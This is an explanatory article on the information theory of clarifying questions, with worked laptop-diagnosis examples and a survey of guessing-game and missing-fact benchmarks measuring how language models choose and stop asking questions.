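# Why language models ask poor clarifying questions: direct prompting versus structured query selection

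## What makes a clarifying question informative

An assistant asks a clarifying question when it needs a fact it doesn't have, such as which of two meanings a user intended or when a patient's pain began. It can learn these facts only by asking, and each question uses a turn of the conversation, so the choice of question matters. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) observes that current language models often produce insightful questions in a single turn but struggle to adapt the next question to earlier answers.

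Suppose a user writes, "My laptop keeps shutting down," and there are eight possible causes. Four are hardware problems (a worn battery, a faulty charger, a blocked fan or a failing memory module) and four are software problems (a bad driver, a broken update, malware or a wrong power setting). The true cause is the hidden target, the fact the questioner is trying to find out. In other conversations, the hidden target might be a diagnosis, a user's intention or the object in a guessing game.

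Direct prompting, the simplest way to get a question out of a language model, gives the model the conversation and tells it to ask the next question. It might produce "Does it still happen with a different charger?" No separate step compares that question with alternatives. Structured query selection adds that step. The model proposes several candidate questions, perhaps including the charger question and "Does it still shut down if you start it from a clean system on a USB stick?" A program scores each candidate by an explicit rule, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Here the USB question scores highest. A software fault should vanish when the laptop runs different software, while a hardware fault should persist, so the reply "Yes, it still does" rules out four causes, whereas an answer to the charger question would most likely have ruled out one.

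### Belief, entropy and expected gain

A scoring rule of this kind starts from a belief, which is the set of probabilities the questioner currently assigns to the possible hidden targets. It also needs an answer model, which gives the probability of each answer to a question if a particular target were the true one. Statisticians call this probability the likelihood. *Depth or Description?* (2026) shows one way to obtain it from a language model. The system prompts the model to assume that a given cause is true and predict which outcome would follow, then reads the probabilities the model assigns to the permitted outcomes.

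Write $p(t)$ for the belief in target $t$ and $p(a \mid t)$ for the answer model. When answer $a$ arrives, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

$$p(t \mid a) = \frac{p(t)\,p(a \mid t)}{p(a)}, \qquad p(a) = \sum_t p(t)\,p(a \mid t).$$

Each target's probability goes up or down according to how likely the answer was if that target is the correct one, and the division makes the probabilities sum to one again.

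Entropy, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, measures how uncertain a belief is:

$$H(T) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(t)}.$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Eight equally likely targets have an entropy of $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, four have 2 bits, and a single certain target has 0 bits.

The expected information gain of a question is the average reduction in entropy about the hidden target that the question should bring, computed before the answer is known:

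$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H(T) - \sum_a p(a)\,H(T \mid a).$$

For each possible answer, the questioner works out the belief that would follow, takes its entropy and weights it by how likely the answer is. The same number comes out of a calculation on the answers:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H(A) - \sum_t p(t)\,H(A \mid t).$$

A question's expected information gain is the average amount by which its answer reduces uncertainty about the target. It also equals the entropy of the answer minus the average entropy the answer would still have if the questioner knew the target, because an answer reveals as much about the target, on average, as the target would reveal about the answer. The second form often takes much less computation. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) point out in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* that it avoids computing a new belief for every combination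 of question and answer, and that there are usually far fewer possible answers than possible targets. They also explain that a good question is one whose answer is uncertain overall even though each hypothesis about the target predicts it confidently, so the hypotheses disagree and any answer counts against some of them.

The measure dates from 1956, when the statistician Dennis Lindley used Shannon's work to define the information that an experiment provides, given what the experimenter believed beforehand. Lindley had in mind cases where the object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". His idea grew into the field of Bayesian experimental design, which Rainforth, Foster and colleagues review in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023). In a conversation, the question is the experiment and the answer is the outcome. Much of the field concerns the adaptive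 case, in which the experimenter updates the belief after each outcome and uses the updated belief to score the next experiment. According to Rainforth and colleagues, this usually works better than fixing every experiment in advance. An interview can reveal more than a printed questionnaire of the same length for much the same reason.

### The laptop, worked through

If all eight causes are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits. If the user runs the USB test correctly, either result leaves four causes, with an entropy of 2 bits. The expected gain is $3 - 2 = 1$ bit, the most that any yes-or-no question can provide.

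The charger question tests one cause. The shutdowns stop with probability 1/8, in which case the charger is the cause. They continue with probability 7/8, which leaves seven causes and an entropy of $\log_2 7 \approx 2.81$ bits. The average remaining entropy is $\tfrac{7}{8} \times 2.81 \approx 2.46$ bits, so the expected gain is about 0.54 bits. Psychologists call a question that tests a single candidate "hypothesis-scanning" and a question about a feature that several candidates share "constraint-seeking". *Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi, 2024) applies these terms to language models.

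Real users make mistakes. Suppose that one time in ten the user reports the USB test wrongly, whichever way it really came out, and that the reply is "Yes, it still shuts down." A hardware cause predicts this reply with probability 0.9 and a software cause with probability 0.1. Multiplying each by the old belief of 1/8 gives 0.1125 for every hardware cause and 0.0125 for every software cause. The eight products sum to 0.5, and dividing by that sum gives the new belief: 0.225 for each hardware cause and 0.025 for each software cause. Its entropy is

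$$4 \times 0.225 \times \log_2 \frac{1}{0.225} + 4 \times 0.025 \times \log_2 \frac{1}{0.025} \approx 1.94 + 0.53 = 2.47 \text{ bits}.$$

A "no" would swap the probabilities and leave the same uncertainty, so the expected gain is about $3 - 2.47 = 0.53$ bits. The ten percent error rate reduces the question's value by nearly half and makes it slightly less informative than the charger question.

Finally, the answer to "Did the last shutdown fall on an even-numbered day?" has nothing to do with the fault. It is as likely to be yes as no under every cause, so it doesn't change the belief about the cause, and the gain is 0.

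The calculation in terms of answers gives the same four results and makes the reason for them easier to see (all figures in bits):

| Question | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy of the answer once the cause is known | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| USB test, always reported correctly | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Different charger | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 |
| USB test, reported correctly 90% of the time | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
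| Even-numbered day | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The assistant cannot predict the answers to three of these questions at all, yet their gains range from 1 bit to zero. Unpredictability helps only when it comes from not knowing the target. In *Towards a theory of heuristic and optimal planning for sequential information search*, Nelson, Meder and Jones (2018) prove that the entropy of the answer equals the expected gain in the special case where every target fixes the answer to every question. If the targets are also equally likely and the questions are yes-or-no, a questioner can choose the best question without calculating logarithms, by asking the one that comes closest to splitting the remaining candidates in half.

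Scoring questions by the uncertainty of their answers is misleading when an answer would stay uncertain even if the questioner knew the target. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with a game of Twenty Questions about a famous person. The answer to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits, of which 0.17 would remain if the questioner knew who the person was, so the question gains 0.80 bits. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" has an entropy of 0.89 bits, but 0.88 would remain, because knowing that the person is Barack Obama, for example, hardly settles the answer. The question gains only 0.01 bits, yet scoring by answer uncertainty would rank it close to the first. Houlsby and colleagues describe the same fault in machine-learning systems that choose which data to label. Systems that look only for uncertain outcomes can repeatedly choose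 the noisiest cases.

An expected gain is also only as accurate as the assistant's model of how the user answers. If the assistant assumes the user is always right when the true accuracy is 90%, it calculates a gain of 1 bit for the USB question instead of 0.53. After the answer, it sets the probability of four causes to zero, and one time in ten the true cause is among them. Later answers can't correct this error, because Bayes' rule multiplies that zero by the likelihood of each new answer.

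### Expected and realised gain

Expected gain is calculated before a question is answered. Realised information gain is the reduction in entropy from the actual answer, so it depends partly on luck. The charger question realises all 3 bits if the charger is at fault and only 0.19 bits otherwise, which averages to 0.54 bits over many laptops. A poor question can therefore yield more information than a good one in any single conversation.

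Realised gain can even be negative. Suppose the user who answered "yes" to the USB test repeats it, with the same independent one-in-ten chance of error, and answers "no". The two reports cancel, the belief returns to eight equal probabilities, and the entropy rises from 2.47 bits back to 3. The second test was still worth running because its expected gain was about 0.21 bits. Expected gain is never negative when it is calculated from the questioner's own belief and answer model.

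The difference between expected and realised information gain matters when rewarding good questions. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) defines the two as alternative rewards for training a language model. Its realised reward is the logarithm of the factor by which the answer raised the probability of the true target, which differs slightly from a drop in entropy. For the 90% USB test, a correct report raises the probability of the true cause from 0.125 to 0.225, for a reward of 0.85 bits. A wrong report lowers it to 0.025, for a reward of −2.32 bits. Weighted by how often each report occurs, the mean reward is again 0.53 bits. This equals the expected gain, but individual rewards vary considerably around it.

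### What greedy selection leaves out

Greedy selection asks the question with the highest expected gain, updates the belief and repeats. Because it does not plan later questions, it can produce a worse sequence of questions than planning ahead would, even when the answers are perfectly reliable.

Nelson and colleagues give an example with eight equally likely characters and a fixed list of features to ask about. One feature splits the characters four and four, so asking about it gains 1 bit of information. Two others split them three and five, for 0.954 bits each, and the rest single out one character each, for 0.544 bits. Greedy selection, which always picks the question with the highest immediate gain, starts with the even split and needs 3.25 questions on average to identify the character, while the best plan starts with a three-five split and needs 3.125.

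The even split leads into a dead end. Each group of four that it leaves has no even split of its own on the list, only three-to-one splits, and finishing from there takes 2.25 further questions on average. After the three-five split, the larger group can still divide two and three. The smaller group then needs 1.67 more questions on average and the larger 2.4, which gives

$$1 + \tfrac{3}{8} \times 1.67 + \tfrac{5}{8} \times 2.4 \approx 3.125.$$

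After the second question, the plan that started behind is ahead, with 1.91 bits in total against 1.81. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) uses this recursion, one question plus the weighted number of questions still needed, to compute the best achievable play as a benchmark. Greedy selection falls short in the example because the list of features is short. It would be optimal here if the questioner could ask about any group of characters, such as "Is it Maria, Frank or Ana?"

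A gap of four percent is small, and the gap has a known limit when answers follow with certainty from the target. For that case, Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, cite a guarantee that greedy selection needs at most $\ln(1/p_{\min}) + 1$ times as many questions as the best plan, where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the least likely target. For eight equally likely targets, that factor is about 3.1. The guarantee does not cover noisy answers. In the more general problem they use to represent noise, they found cases where greedy selection by information gain needs on the order of $n/\log n$ times as many questions as the best plan for $n$ hypotheses.

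Greedy selection, which scores each question by its immediate information gain, can fail when questions complement each other. Suppose a laptop blinks an error code, and the fault is equally likely to be in the fan or the memory module. On one laptop model, three blinks mean the fan and four mean the memory. On another, equally common model, the codes are reversed. Neither the number of blinks nor the laptop model helps identify the fault on its own, but the two together identify it with certainty. Greedy selection scores each question at zero, so it gives no basis for asking either. *Leveraged Learning* (2026) notes that a question worth little now "may unlock a cascade later".

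Planning every question in advance is rarely feasible, because the number of possible plans grows faster than exponentially with the number of available questions. Some methods compromise by looking a few turns ahead. People mostly do not plan ahead either. In *Stepwise versus globally optimal search in children and adults*, Meder, Nelson and colleagues (2019) gave 151 children and 101 adults a guessing game in which finding the most efficient first question required planning. Both groups tended to choose questions by considering only the next step, so a language model that did the same would be doing roughly what adults do.

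### Information about what, and for what

A high score means that a question should reduce uncertainty about the chosen target, but that target may not be what the user needs to know. Suppose the laptop's owner only wants to know whether the warranty will pay, and it covers everything except a worn battery. The USB test still gives 1 bit about the cause, but only about 0.14 bits about the warranty. "Does it still happen with a new battery?" gives 0.54 bits about the cause and settles whether the warranty will pay. An assistant that scored questions by what they reveal about the cause would choose the USB test over the more useful battery question.

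Even when the target is the right one, a higher-scoring question may not be more useful. Nelson and colleagues show that if the questioner must guess after a single question, every question that rules anything out is equally good, provided that the targets are equally likely and the answers reliable. With the laptop, the even split leaves a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly. The charger question gives the same chance, because it identifies the cause one time in eight and otherwise leaves a guess among seven. The even split's higher score reflects a real advantage only if more questions follow. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection to expected information gain, which ignores both how much the answer will improve the assistant's eventual action and the burden the question places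 on the user. They score questions by their value of information instead.

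## Guessing games: the questions models choose when simply told to ask

To calculate the expected gain of a question, a researcher needs a list of the possible targets and the answer each would produce. Such a list is rarely available for ordinary conversations, so researchers often measure how well language models choose questions by having them play guessing games such as Twenty Questions and Battleship. One player holds the target, and the other asks yes-or-no questions until it can name the target. In Battleship, the target is a hidden arrangement of ships on a grid.

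Psychologists used the game first, finding from the 1960s on that young children tend to name one candidate after another, while older children ask about features that several candidates share. *ChatGPT's Information Seeking Strategy* (Bertolazzi, Mazzaccara and colleagues, 2023) applied the same test to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Each game used a list of eight objects that a good first question could split into two groups of four, and a good second question could narrow to two. Another copy of the model acted as the simulated user, which was given the hidden target and answered in place of a person. A player that always halves the list needs 3.5 questions on average, counting the one that names the object, and naming the objects one by one takes about 4. GPT-3.5 averaged 7.24, even in the games it won, which were the only ones the researchers kept.

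The model's opening questions were nearly as informative as possible, and 74% of all its questions were about shared features. But on the second turn, 39% of its questions gained nothing, mostly because they did not divide the remaining candidates. In 57% of games, it kept asking after the answers had left a single candidate. When the researchers told it to list the remaining candidates before each question, the average fell to 6.4, so losing track of the candidates explains some of the excess, but probably not most of it. The scoring was rough because GPT-3.5 also supplied the answers for each candidate, and it got 83% of a checked sample right.

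Zhang, Lu and Jaitly (2024), in *Probing the Multi-turn Planning Capabilities of LLMs via 20 Question Games*, gave each model 20 turns to identify an everyday thing or a celebrity without a list of candidates. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, identified 31% of the things and 50% of the celebrities. Weaker models started guessing too early, repeated questions in different words, or made guesses that contradicted earlier answers. GPT-4 also beat human players by a large margin, so its low success rate partly reflects how hard the game is.

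### Repetitive questions

*GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025) allowed questions of any form, such as "What material is it made of?" The questioner had up to 50 turns to identify an everyday object without a list of candidates. The researchers ran each setting on 858 objects, one game per object, mostly with the open model Llama 3.3 70B in every role.

Without a list, they could not calculate the gain directly, so they devised two substitutes. For the first, another language model reads each question and answer and names the concepts that the answer supports, such as "metal" or "kitchen appliance", with a score for how strongly it supports each one. A program multiplies the weight of each concept $c$ by $e$ to the power of its score and rescales the weights to sum to one. The gain is the distance between the new weights and the old:

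$$\mathrm{Gain} = \sum_c b_{\text{new}}(c)\,\log\frac{b_{\text{new}}(c)}{b_{\text{old}}(c)}.$$

The other measure uses ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts. A program keeps the objects that match at least one fact implied by the answer and measures how much the pool has shrunk, so going from 800 objects to 200 is a gain of 2 bits. Both measures use the actual answer, so they are versions of realised gain.

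Games with a higher average gain ended sooner. A one-standard-deviation increase in the concept-based measure was associated with a 43% shorter expected game, and the same increase in the ConceptNet measure with a 19% shorter one. The choice of object could explain part of this correlation, since easy objects may both yield informative answers and be quick to guess.

The experiments with prompts are stronger evidence because they changed the instructions while keeping the model and the objects the same. Llama tended to get stuck on one kind of question, asking whether the object was made in Ohio, then in New York, then in Germany. Hutson and colleagues call this "enumerative questioning" and found that gain dropped sharply the longer it continued. They sorted questions into five types (attribute, function, location, category and direct guess) and forbade Llama to ask two of the same type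 in a row, which raised its success rate from 39.4% to 80.0%. The rate reached 97.4% when they instead required open-ended questions for everything except direct guesses. The same requirement raised GPT-4o's rate from 64.1% to 98.5% and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's from 74.1% to 87.3%.

Open-ended questions could have produced this much improvement without Llama getting any better at choosing between similar questions, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, while "It's shiny and metallic" can carry several. But the standard rules already allowed open-ended questions, and Llama used them only 5.9% of the time. The ban on repetition is better evidence about how Llama chooses questions, since it supplied no facts about the object and didn't restrict the form of the questions. Llama could evidently produce much better sequences of questions than it did by default. Two volunteers who had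 never seen the game won 88.8% of their 80 games without any such rule.

### Forty cities, with and without the list

These earlier experiments did not show how much depends on seeing the candidates and how much on reasoning before asking. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira, 2026) varied both. The hidden target was one of the world's 40 most populous cities, so the starting entropy was $\log_2 40 = 5.32$ bits. The questioner had 30 turns to name it. Each city was the target three times, giving 120 games for each model in each condition.

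Two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, ran the game. One answered the questions, and the other deleted the cities that each answer ruled out. In some games the questioner saw the updated list, arranged by region and country, before every turn, and in others it saw only the conversation. The models that asked the questions already had the right strategy in their prompt, an instruction to eliminate about half of the remaining possibilities with each question.

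| Questioner | Step-by-step reasoning | Games won, list shown | Average turns | Games won, list hidden | Average turns | Bits gained, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 100% | 9.3 | 81% | 18.7 | 5.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, further trained on language games | No | 100% | 9.6 | 78% | 17.2 | 5.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 77% | 16.0 | 8% | 29.6 | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 100% | 8.9 | 94% | 15.8 | 5.32 |
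| Qwen3-30B | No | 100% | 8.0 | 10% | 29.1 | 3.81 |
| Qwen3-30B | Yes | 100% | 7.1 | 93% | 14.9 | 5.11 |

Always halving the list would take about six turns, including the one that names the city. When the list was visible, Qwen3-30B with reasoning took only a little over one turn more than that. Hiding the list roughly doubled the number of turns for every model that still won most of its games. Some of this increase was unavoidable because the prompt omitted the fact that the target was among the 40 largest cities. A model that had narrowed the search to Brazil still had to consider every Brazilian city, while the program's list contained only a few.

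The very low success rates without the list are harder to interpret. Qwen3-8B without reasoning won only 8% of its games, even though it gained 4.95 of the 5.32 bits, which usually leaves one or two cities. A questioner wins by naming the city, but the prompt also included the instruction "Avoid questions that reveal the specific target", which a model could take as a ban on naming it. Many of these losses may therefore have occurred because the model never named the city. That explanation fits Qwen3-30B without reasoning less well. It gained only 3.81 bits, which leaves about three cities on average, so its questions were also less informative.

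Qwen3-8B is a cleaner test of reasoning than Qwen3-30B, because the researchers could switch reasoning on and off in the same model. The two versions of Qwen3-30B are separate releases, which may differ in other ways. Switching reasoning on in Qwen3-8B raised its success rate without the list from 8% to 94%. Reasoning is not essential for this game, though, since Llama-3.1-8B won 81% of its games without it.

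### Did the models pass over better questions?

Pedrozo and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract every question that appeared in the models' reasoning before they asked one, then calculated how much information each would have gained in that game. The models considered between 5 and 10 questions per turn on average. With the list shown, Qwen3-8B asked the most informative of these on 36% of turns and Qwen3-30B on 26%. With the list hidden, they did so on 19% and 25% of turns, respectively.

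The researchers calculated these gains from the true answer, so they are realised gains rather than expected ones, and they don't by themselves show that the models passed over a better question of their own on most turns. The best questions that Qwen3-30B considered with the list in view averaged 1.40 bits, which can't be an expected gain because a yes-or-no question has an expected gain of at most 1 bit.

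This scoring can count the question with the highest expected gain as a mistake. Suppose that all 40 cities remain and the model considers five questions. One splits the cities 20 and 20, and each of the other four asks about a different country that has five cities on the list. The even split is the right choice because its expected gain is 1 bit, against 0.54 for each country question. But half the time the hidden city is in one of those four countries, and the question about that country would have realised 3 bits, so the analysis would count the even split as wrong. A questioner that chose the even split on every such turn would score only 50%, and the best question it considered on each turn would realise 2 bits on average.

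The 19% to 36% should therefore be compared with some unknown figure below 100%. Choosing at random among the considered questions would find the best one about 10% to 20% of the time, so the models did one and a half to two times as well as chance. Scoring each considered question before its answer is known would show how many better ones the models actually passed over, and it requires only counting the remaining cities that fit each possible answer. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) scores its Twenty Questions games this way, by the share of the remaining uncertainty that a question is expected to remove.

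The average gain of the questions the models asked is more trustworthy, because every city was the target equally often, so luck largely cancels out. When the models could see the list, the average was 0.77 bits per turn for Qwen3-30B and 0.66 for Qwen3-8B. Always halving the list would average about 0.9, since a turn that only names the last remaining city gains nothing. The models asked less informative questions than they could have, but the shortfall was much smaller than it appears from the 19% to 36% figures.

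### Models released in 2026

Models released in 2026 still show the deficit, though its size varies widely between models and games. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.6, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 in 408 games. The questioner sees between 4 and 1,024 opening paragraphs from Wikipedia and has to identify one of them, using no more questions than perfect halving would need (ten for 1,024 paragraphs). Another copy of the same model answers, seeing only the target paragraph and the current question. As in the city game, the prompt tells the questioner to aim for even splits.

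An opening question that splits the paragraphs evenly should get a "yes" half the time. The six models' rates were 49%, 49%, 44%, 41%, 34% and 22%. A 41% chance of "yes" still gives an expected gain of 0.98 bits and a 34% chance gives 0.92, so most of these openings could have been close to ideal. At 22%, the gain is at most 0.76 bits. The tendency to ask narrow questions was as strong with eight paragraphs as with 1,024, so Potash attributed it to how the models choose questions rather than to difficulty reading long texts. Mistaken "no" answers could also have lowered these rates.

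Small losses matter in this game because the questioner has no spare turns. Five of the models won between 45 and 56 of their 68 games. Their results fit a 92.8% chance of getting through each round, which means a 47% chance of getting through ten. In the games these five lost, questions that failed to separate the target from the other paragraphs outnumbered wrong answers by 1.73 to 1. Claude Opus 5 won only 28 games, but 82% of its failures came from wrong answers by the copy that held the target, so its low score is little evidence of how good its questions were.

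Only two of the six models gained a full bit per question, and only those two sometimes asked about the articles' titles, such as whether the title began with a letter in the first half of the alphabet. This is a clever way to split a set of encyclopedia articles evenly, but it can't be used to clarify a user's intention, which has no title.

Models find it harder to ask about properties they have to reason out. In *AFFORDANCE20Q* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the player must work out what a hidden object can be used for, such as piercing or conducting heat. The player sees eight possible uses and can ask up to 20 questions about the object's material, shape, size and surface. Across 1,009 games, the best of 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, won 45.9%. The 2026 models DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro won 41.3% and 40.5%. Human players won 64.2% of a smaller set. After about five turns,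 the models' questions yielded almost no new information, but both DeepSeek models used about 17 to 19 turns even in the games they won.

A program that always asked the question that reduced entropy the most, without knowing the target, won 51.2% of games in an average of 4.6 turns. It beat every model and asked far fewer questions. The program had an advantage because it could check each question against ten example objects for every use. Better questions alone would not have closed the whole gap, because the models also lacked some of the knowledge that the game requires. When Jiang and colleagues told them what the object was, they picked the right use only 55% to 76% of the time.

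In both of these games, the questioner can see the possible targets. In *Re-Search*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models work out the central idea of a recent machine-learning paper from a description of the problem it addresses, using up to 100 yes-or-no questions. Three language models rated each guess from 1 to 10. The questioners made most of their progress in the first 30 questions, and only GPT-5.4 kept improving steadily after that. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 got stuck much as Llama had in GuessingGame. Once an answer confirmed a direction, they asked about one variant of it after another, and such questions made up 23% of all they asked.

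Gao and colleagues then separated proposing questions from choosing them. In every round, four models each proposed a question and one of the four picked which to ask. After 30 questions, GPT-OSS-120B, one of the weaker models, scored 4.16 when it played alone, 4.57 when it picked from four questions of its own, and 5.20 when it picked from the four models' questions. The researchers conclude that weaker models can recognise a good question but often can't come up with one. If so, even the best question a model considers may be poor, and counting how often the model picks it wouldn't reveal the problem.

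Their results also show that GPT-5.4 chose poorly among questions. It scored about 5.78 alone but only 5.19 when it picked from a pool that included other models' questions. Its own question was always in the pool, so it could have matched its solo score by picking that one every time.

Gao and colleagues left the newest models out of the game because the papers might have been in their training data. The researchers used GPT-6 Astra only to analyse the transcripts.

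### What games leave out

The games treat every target as equally likely, but some of the things a user might mean are usually likelier than others. If someone asks an assistant to play "Meshuggah" and there is a 60% chance they mean the band, "Do you mean the band?" has an expected gain of 0.97 bits, although it tests only one possibility. In a game with 40 equally likely cities, asking about a single city has an expected gain of 0.17 bits. Checking one guess at a time, which is inefficient in the games, can therefore be sensible with a user whose meaning is fairly clear.

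Simulated users also know the answer to almost every question and give it at once. Zhang and colleagues found that theirs gave wrong answers about 3% of the time. A real person with a broken laptop may not know what a driver is, may misremember when the trouble started, or may give up after the fourth question. The games do not measure how easy a question is to understand or how long its answer takes to find.

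People also ask questions for reasons that expected gain does not capture. *The Efficiency of Question-Asking Strategies in a Real-World Visual Search Task* (2023) analyses many human games about objects in photographs and finds that players ask apparently uninformative questions at particular points in the dialogue. The researchers suggest that these questions serve a practical purpose in the conversation and help the players succeed. For instance, adults often ask one more question to confirm what they already believe. This can expose a mistaken answer, as can repeating the USB test on the laptop.

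Guessing games require the player to ask questions, but an assistant can also answer straight away, state an assumption and continue, or offer two versions and let the user pick. Someone looking for a restaurant may prefer three reasonable suggestions to well-chosen questions about cuisine and price, and scoring each question can't show when making suggestions would be better.

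## Problems with known gaps: can models tell what they need to ask?

An assistant, unlike a player in a guessing game, must notice for itself that it lacks a fact. It must then work out which one, and stop asking once it knows enough. To test these abilities, researchers take a problem with a definite solution and delete one or more facts needed to solve it. Because they chose which facts to delete, they know in advance which questions would make the problem solvable again.

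When the gap is known, researchers can also check whether a model obtained the facts that settle the answer, regardless of its final answer. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* shows why this matters with MediQ, a set of simulated medical interviews. Qwen3-30B chose the correct option 58% to 69% of the time when given only the opening description and no chance to ask anything, so a model could ask useless questions and still score well.

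### A small logic problem

Many of these tests use rules about an imaginary person called Alice. Four rules from an example in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* make a complete small problem:

- If Alice is smart, she is jittery.
- If Alice is strange and jittery, she is stubborn.
- If Alice is jittery and worried, she is pleasant.
- If Alice is pleasant, she is worried.

Alice is smart. Is she pleasant?

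Alice must be jittery, because she is smart. If she is also worried, the third rule makes her pleasant. If she isn't worried, she can't be pleasant, because if she were, the fourth rule would make her worried. The answer to "Is Alice worried?" therefore determines whether she is pleasant. The answer to "Is Alice jittery?" already follows from the rules, and "Is Alice strange?" only helps determine whether she is stubborn. If Alice is as likely to be pleasant as not, the first question gains 1 bit of information about whether she is pleasant, and the other two gain 0.

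A small change creates a problem with two missing facts. Suppose we aren't told that Alice is smart, and a fifth rule makes her jittery if she is pleasant. Alice is now pleasant exactly when she is both jittery and worried. If the model asks about one of these and the answer is "no", it can conclude that she is not pleasant, but if the answer is "yes", it still needs the other fact. A model that answers "pleasant" after learning only that Alice is worried is guessing, even if it is right.

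### One missing fact

In *QuestBench*, Li, Kim and Wang (2025) gave models problems that were each missing one fact and asked them to pick the right question from a list. The logic problems resemble the one about Alice but are larger, with 38 facts on average. In the planning problems, the model must find the shortest way to rearrange some blocks without knowing one detail of their starting arrangement. The other two types are school mathematics problems, written as equations or in words. A minimal example is "Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many does she have now?" The model should ask how many she had at first.

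The tests ran between June 2024 and March 2025, so the scores describe older models. OpenAI's o1-preview picked a correct question for 98% of the mathematics problems written as equations and 91% of those written in words, but for only 50% of the logic problems and 42% of the planning problems. The mathematics problems had only three or four facts on average, which left much less to search through. A simple program that worked through the logic rules to a depth of five steps found a correct question 81% of the time.

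Models might pick the wrong question because they can't solve the problem even with all the facts. To check this, Li and colleagues restored the missing fact, had each model solve the complete problem, and rescored its questions on only the problems it had solved. GPT-4o's score on logic questions stayed at 27%, but this is weak evidence against that explanation because all 1,150 logic problems passed the filter for GPT-4o. A problem passed if the model solved any one of its completed versions, and each version had a yes-or-no answer that a model could guess.

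The planning problems are a better test, since a model is unlikely to guess a whole plan. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved complete versions of 4,273 of the 7,500 problems. It picked the right question for 54% of those, compared with 47% of the full set. Being able to solve a problem helped, but the model still picked the wrong question almost half the time.

Models also often failed to notice that a fact was missing. In a separate test, Li and colleagues mixed complete and incomplete problems and told the models to answer "not sure" when they lacked information. About 42% of the planning problems were incomplete, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "not sure" on 4.6% of all the planning problems, Gemini on 1.4% and GPT-4o on 0.7%. Across models and problems, noticing a gap was weakly correlated with naming the missing fact (coefficients between 0.09 and 0.29).

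### Several missing facts

Each *QuestBench* problem is missing only one fact, so a single good question ends the conversation and the benchmark can't test whether a model keeps asking for long enough. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, extends the design to as many as four missing facts. Its dataset, MT-InfoSeek, has 5,251 problems in logic, mathematics, gene regulation, medicine and Twenty Questions. Many of the problems appear more than once, with the same opening facts but a different true answer, which makes 9,006 tasks in all. A model that always guesses the most likely answer will fail some versions.

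The central idea is the smallest sufficient set, the fewest unknown facts that would settle the answer whatever their values turned out to be. In the notation used earlier for entropy, a set of facts $S$ is sufficient for the target $T$ if

$$H(T \mid S = s) = 0 \quad \text{for every possible combination of values } s.$$

For the second version of the Alice problem, the smallest sufficient set is {jittery, worried}. Its size, two, is the number of missing facts.

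The researchers separately tested models' ability to state how many facts were missing, to name the smallest sufficient set all at once, and to hold a conversation in which they asked for one fact at a time and decided when to answer. In the logic and gene conversations, a program supplied the facts. Whenever the rules allowed more than one reply, it gave the one that left the most possibilities open, so that a model could not finish early by luck. For example, if a model asked whether Alice was worried, the program would say yes.

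The models called an incomplete logic problem complete only 0.6% of the time, but they were much worse at judging how much was missing. GPT-5 gave the right number for 93.5% of problems with one missing fact, 50% with two and 25.5% with three. When two facts were missing, models on average underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. The comparison is fair because the answer options included two numbers below the true one and two above it.

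Naming the missing facts was harder still. No model named the exact set for more than 40% of the problems with two missing facts, or more than 20% of those with three. With three missing, GPT-5 scored 17.5%, and telling it how many facts were missing made no real difference (16.5%). This scoring gives no credit for partly correct answers, though. When GPT-5 was told to pick three facts, its choices still included about half of the right ones.

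Qwen3.5-27B solved every logic problem when it had all the facts. When two facts were missing, it named the right pair for only 6% of the problems, or 20.5% when told to pick two. This is much stronger evidence than the filtered scores in *QuestBench* that identifying missing facts is a separate skill from solving the problem.

**Asking and stopping.** Some models did far better in conversation than their ability to name the set would suggest. The table shows results for logic problems with three missing facts and, in the last column, gene problems with four. In the gene problems, genes switch one another on and off by known rules, and the model must work out which stable pattern they reach. A model "gathered enough" if the facts it obtained were enough to determine the answer.

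| Model | Logic: gathered enough | Logic: answered correctly | Logic: average questions | Logic: kept asking after it had enough | Genes: gathered enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.5% | 97.3% | 4.7 | 81.5% | 62.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 90.3% | 95.3% | 5.1 | 81.5% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.8% | 93.5% | 5.5 | 79.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 75.8% | 87.5% | 4.7 | 66.8% | 25.0% |
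| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.5% | 67.5% | 2.8 | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.0% | 69.8% | 3.2 | 29.0% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.5% | 61.8% | 3.7 | 23.3% | 20.0% |

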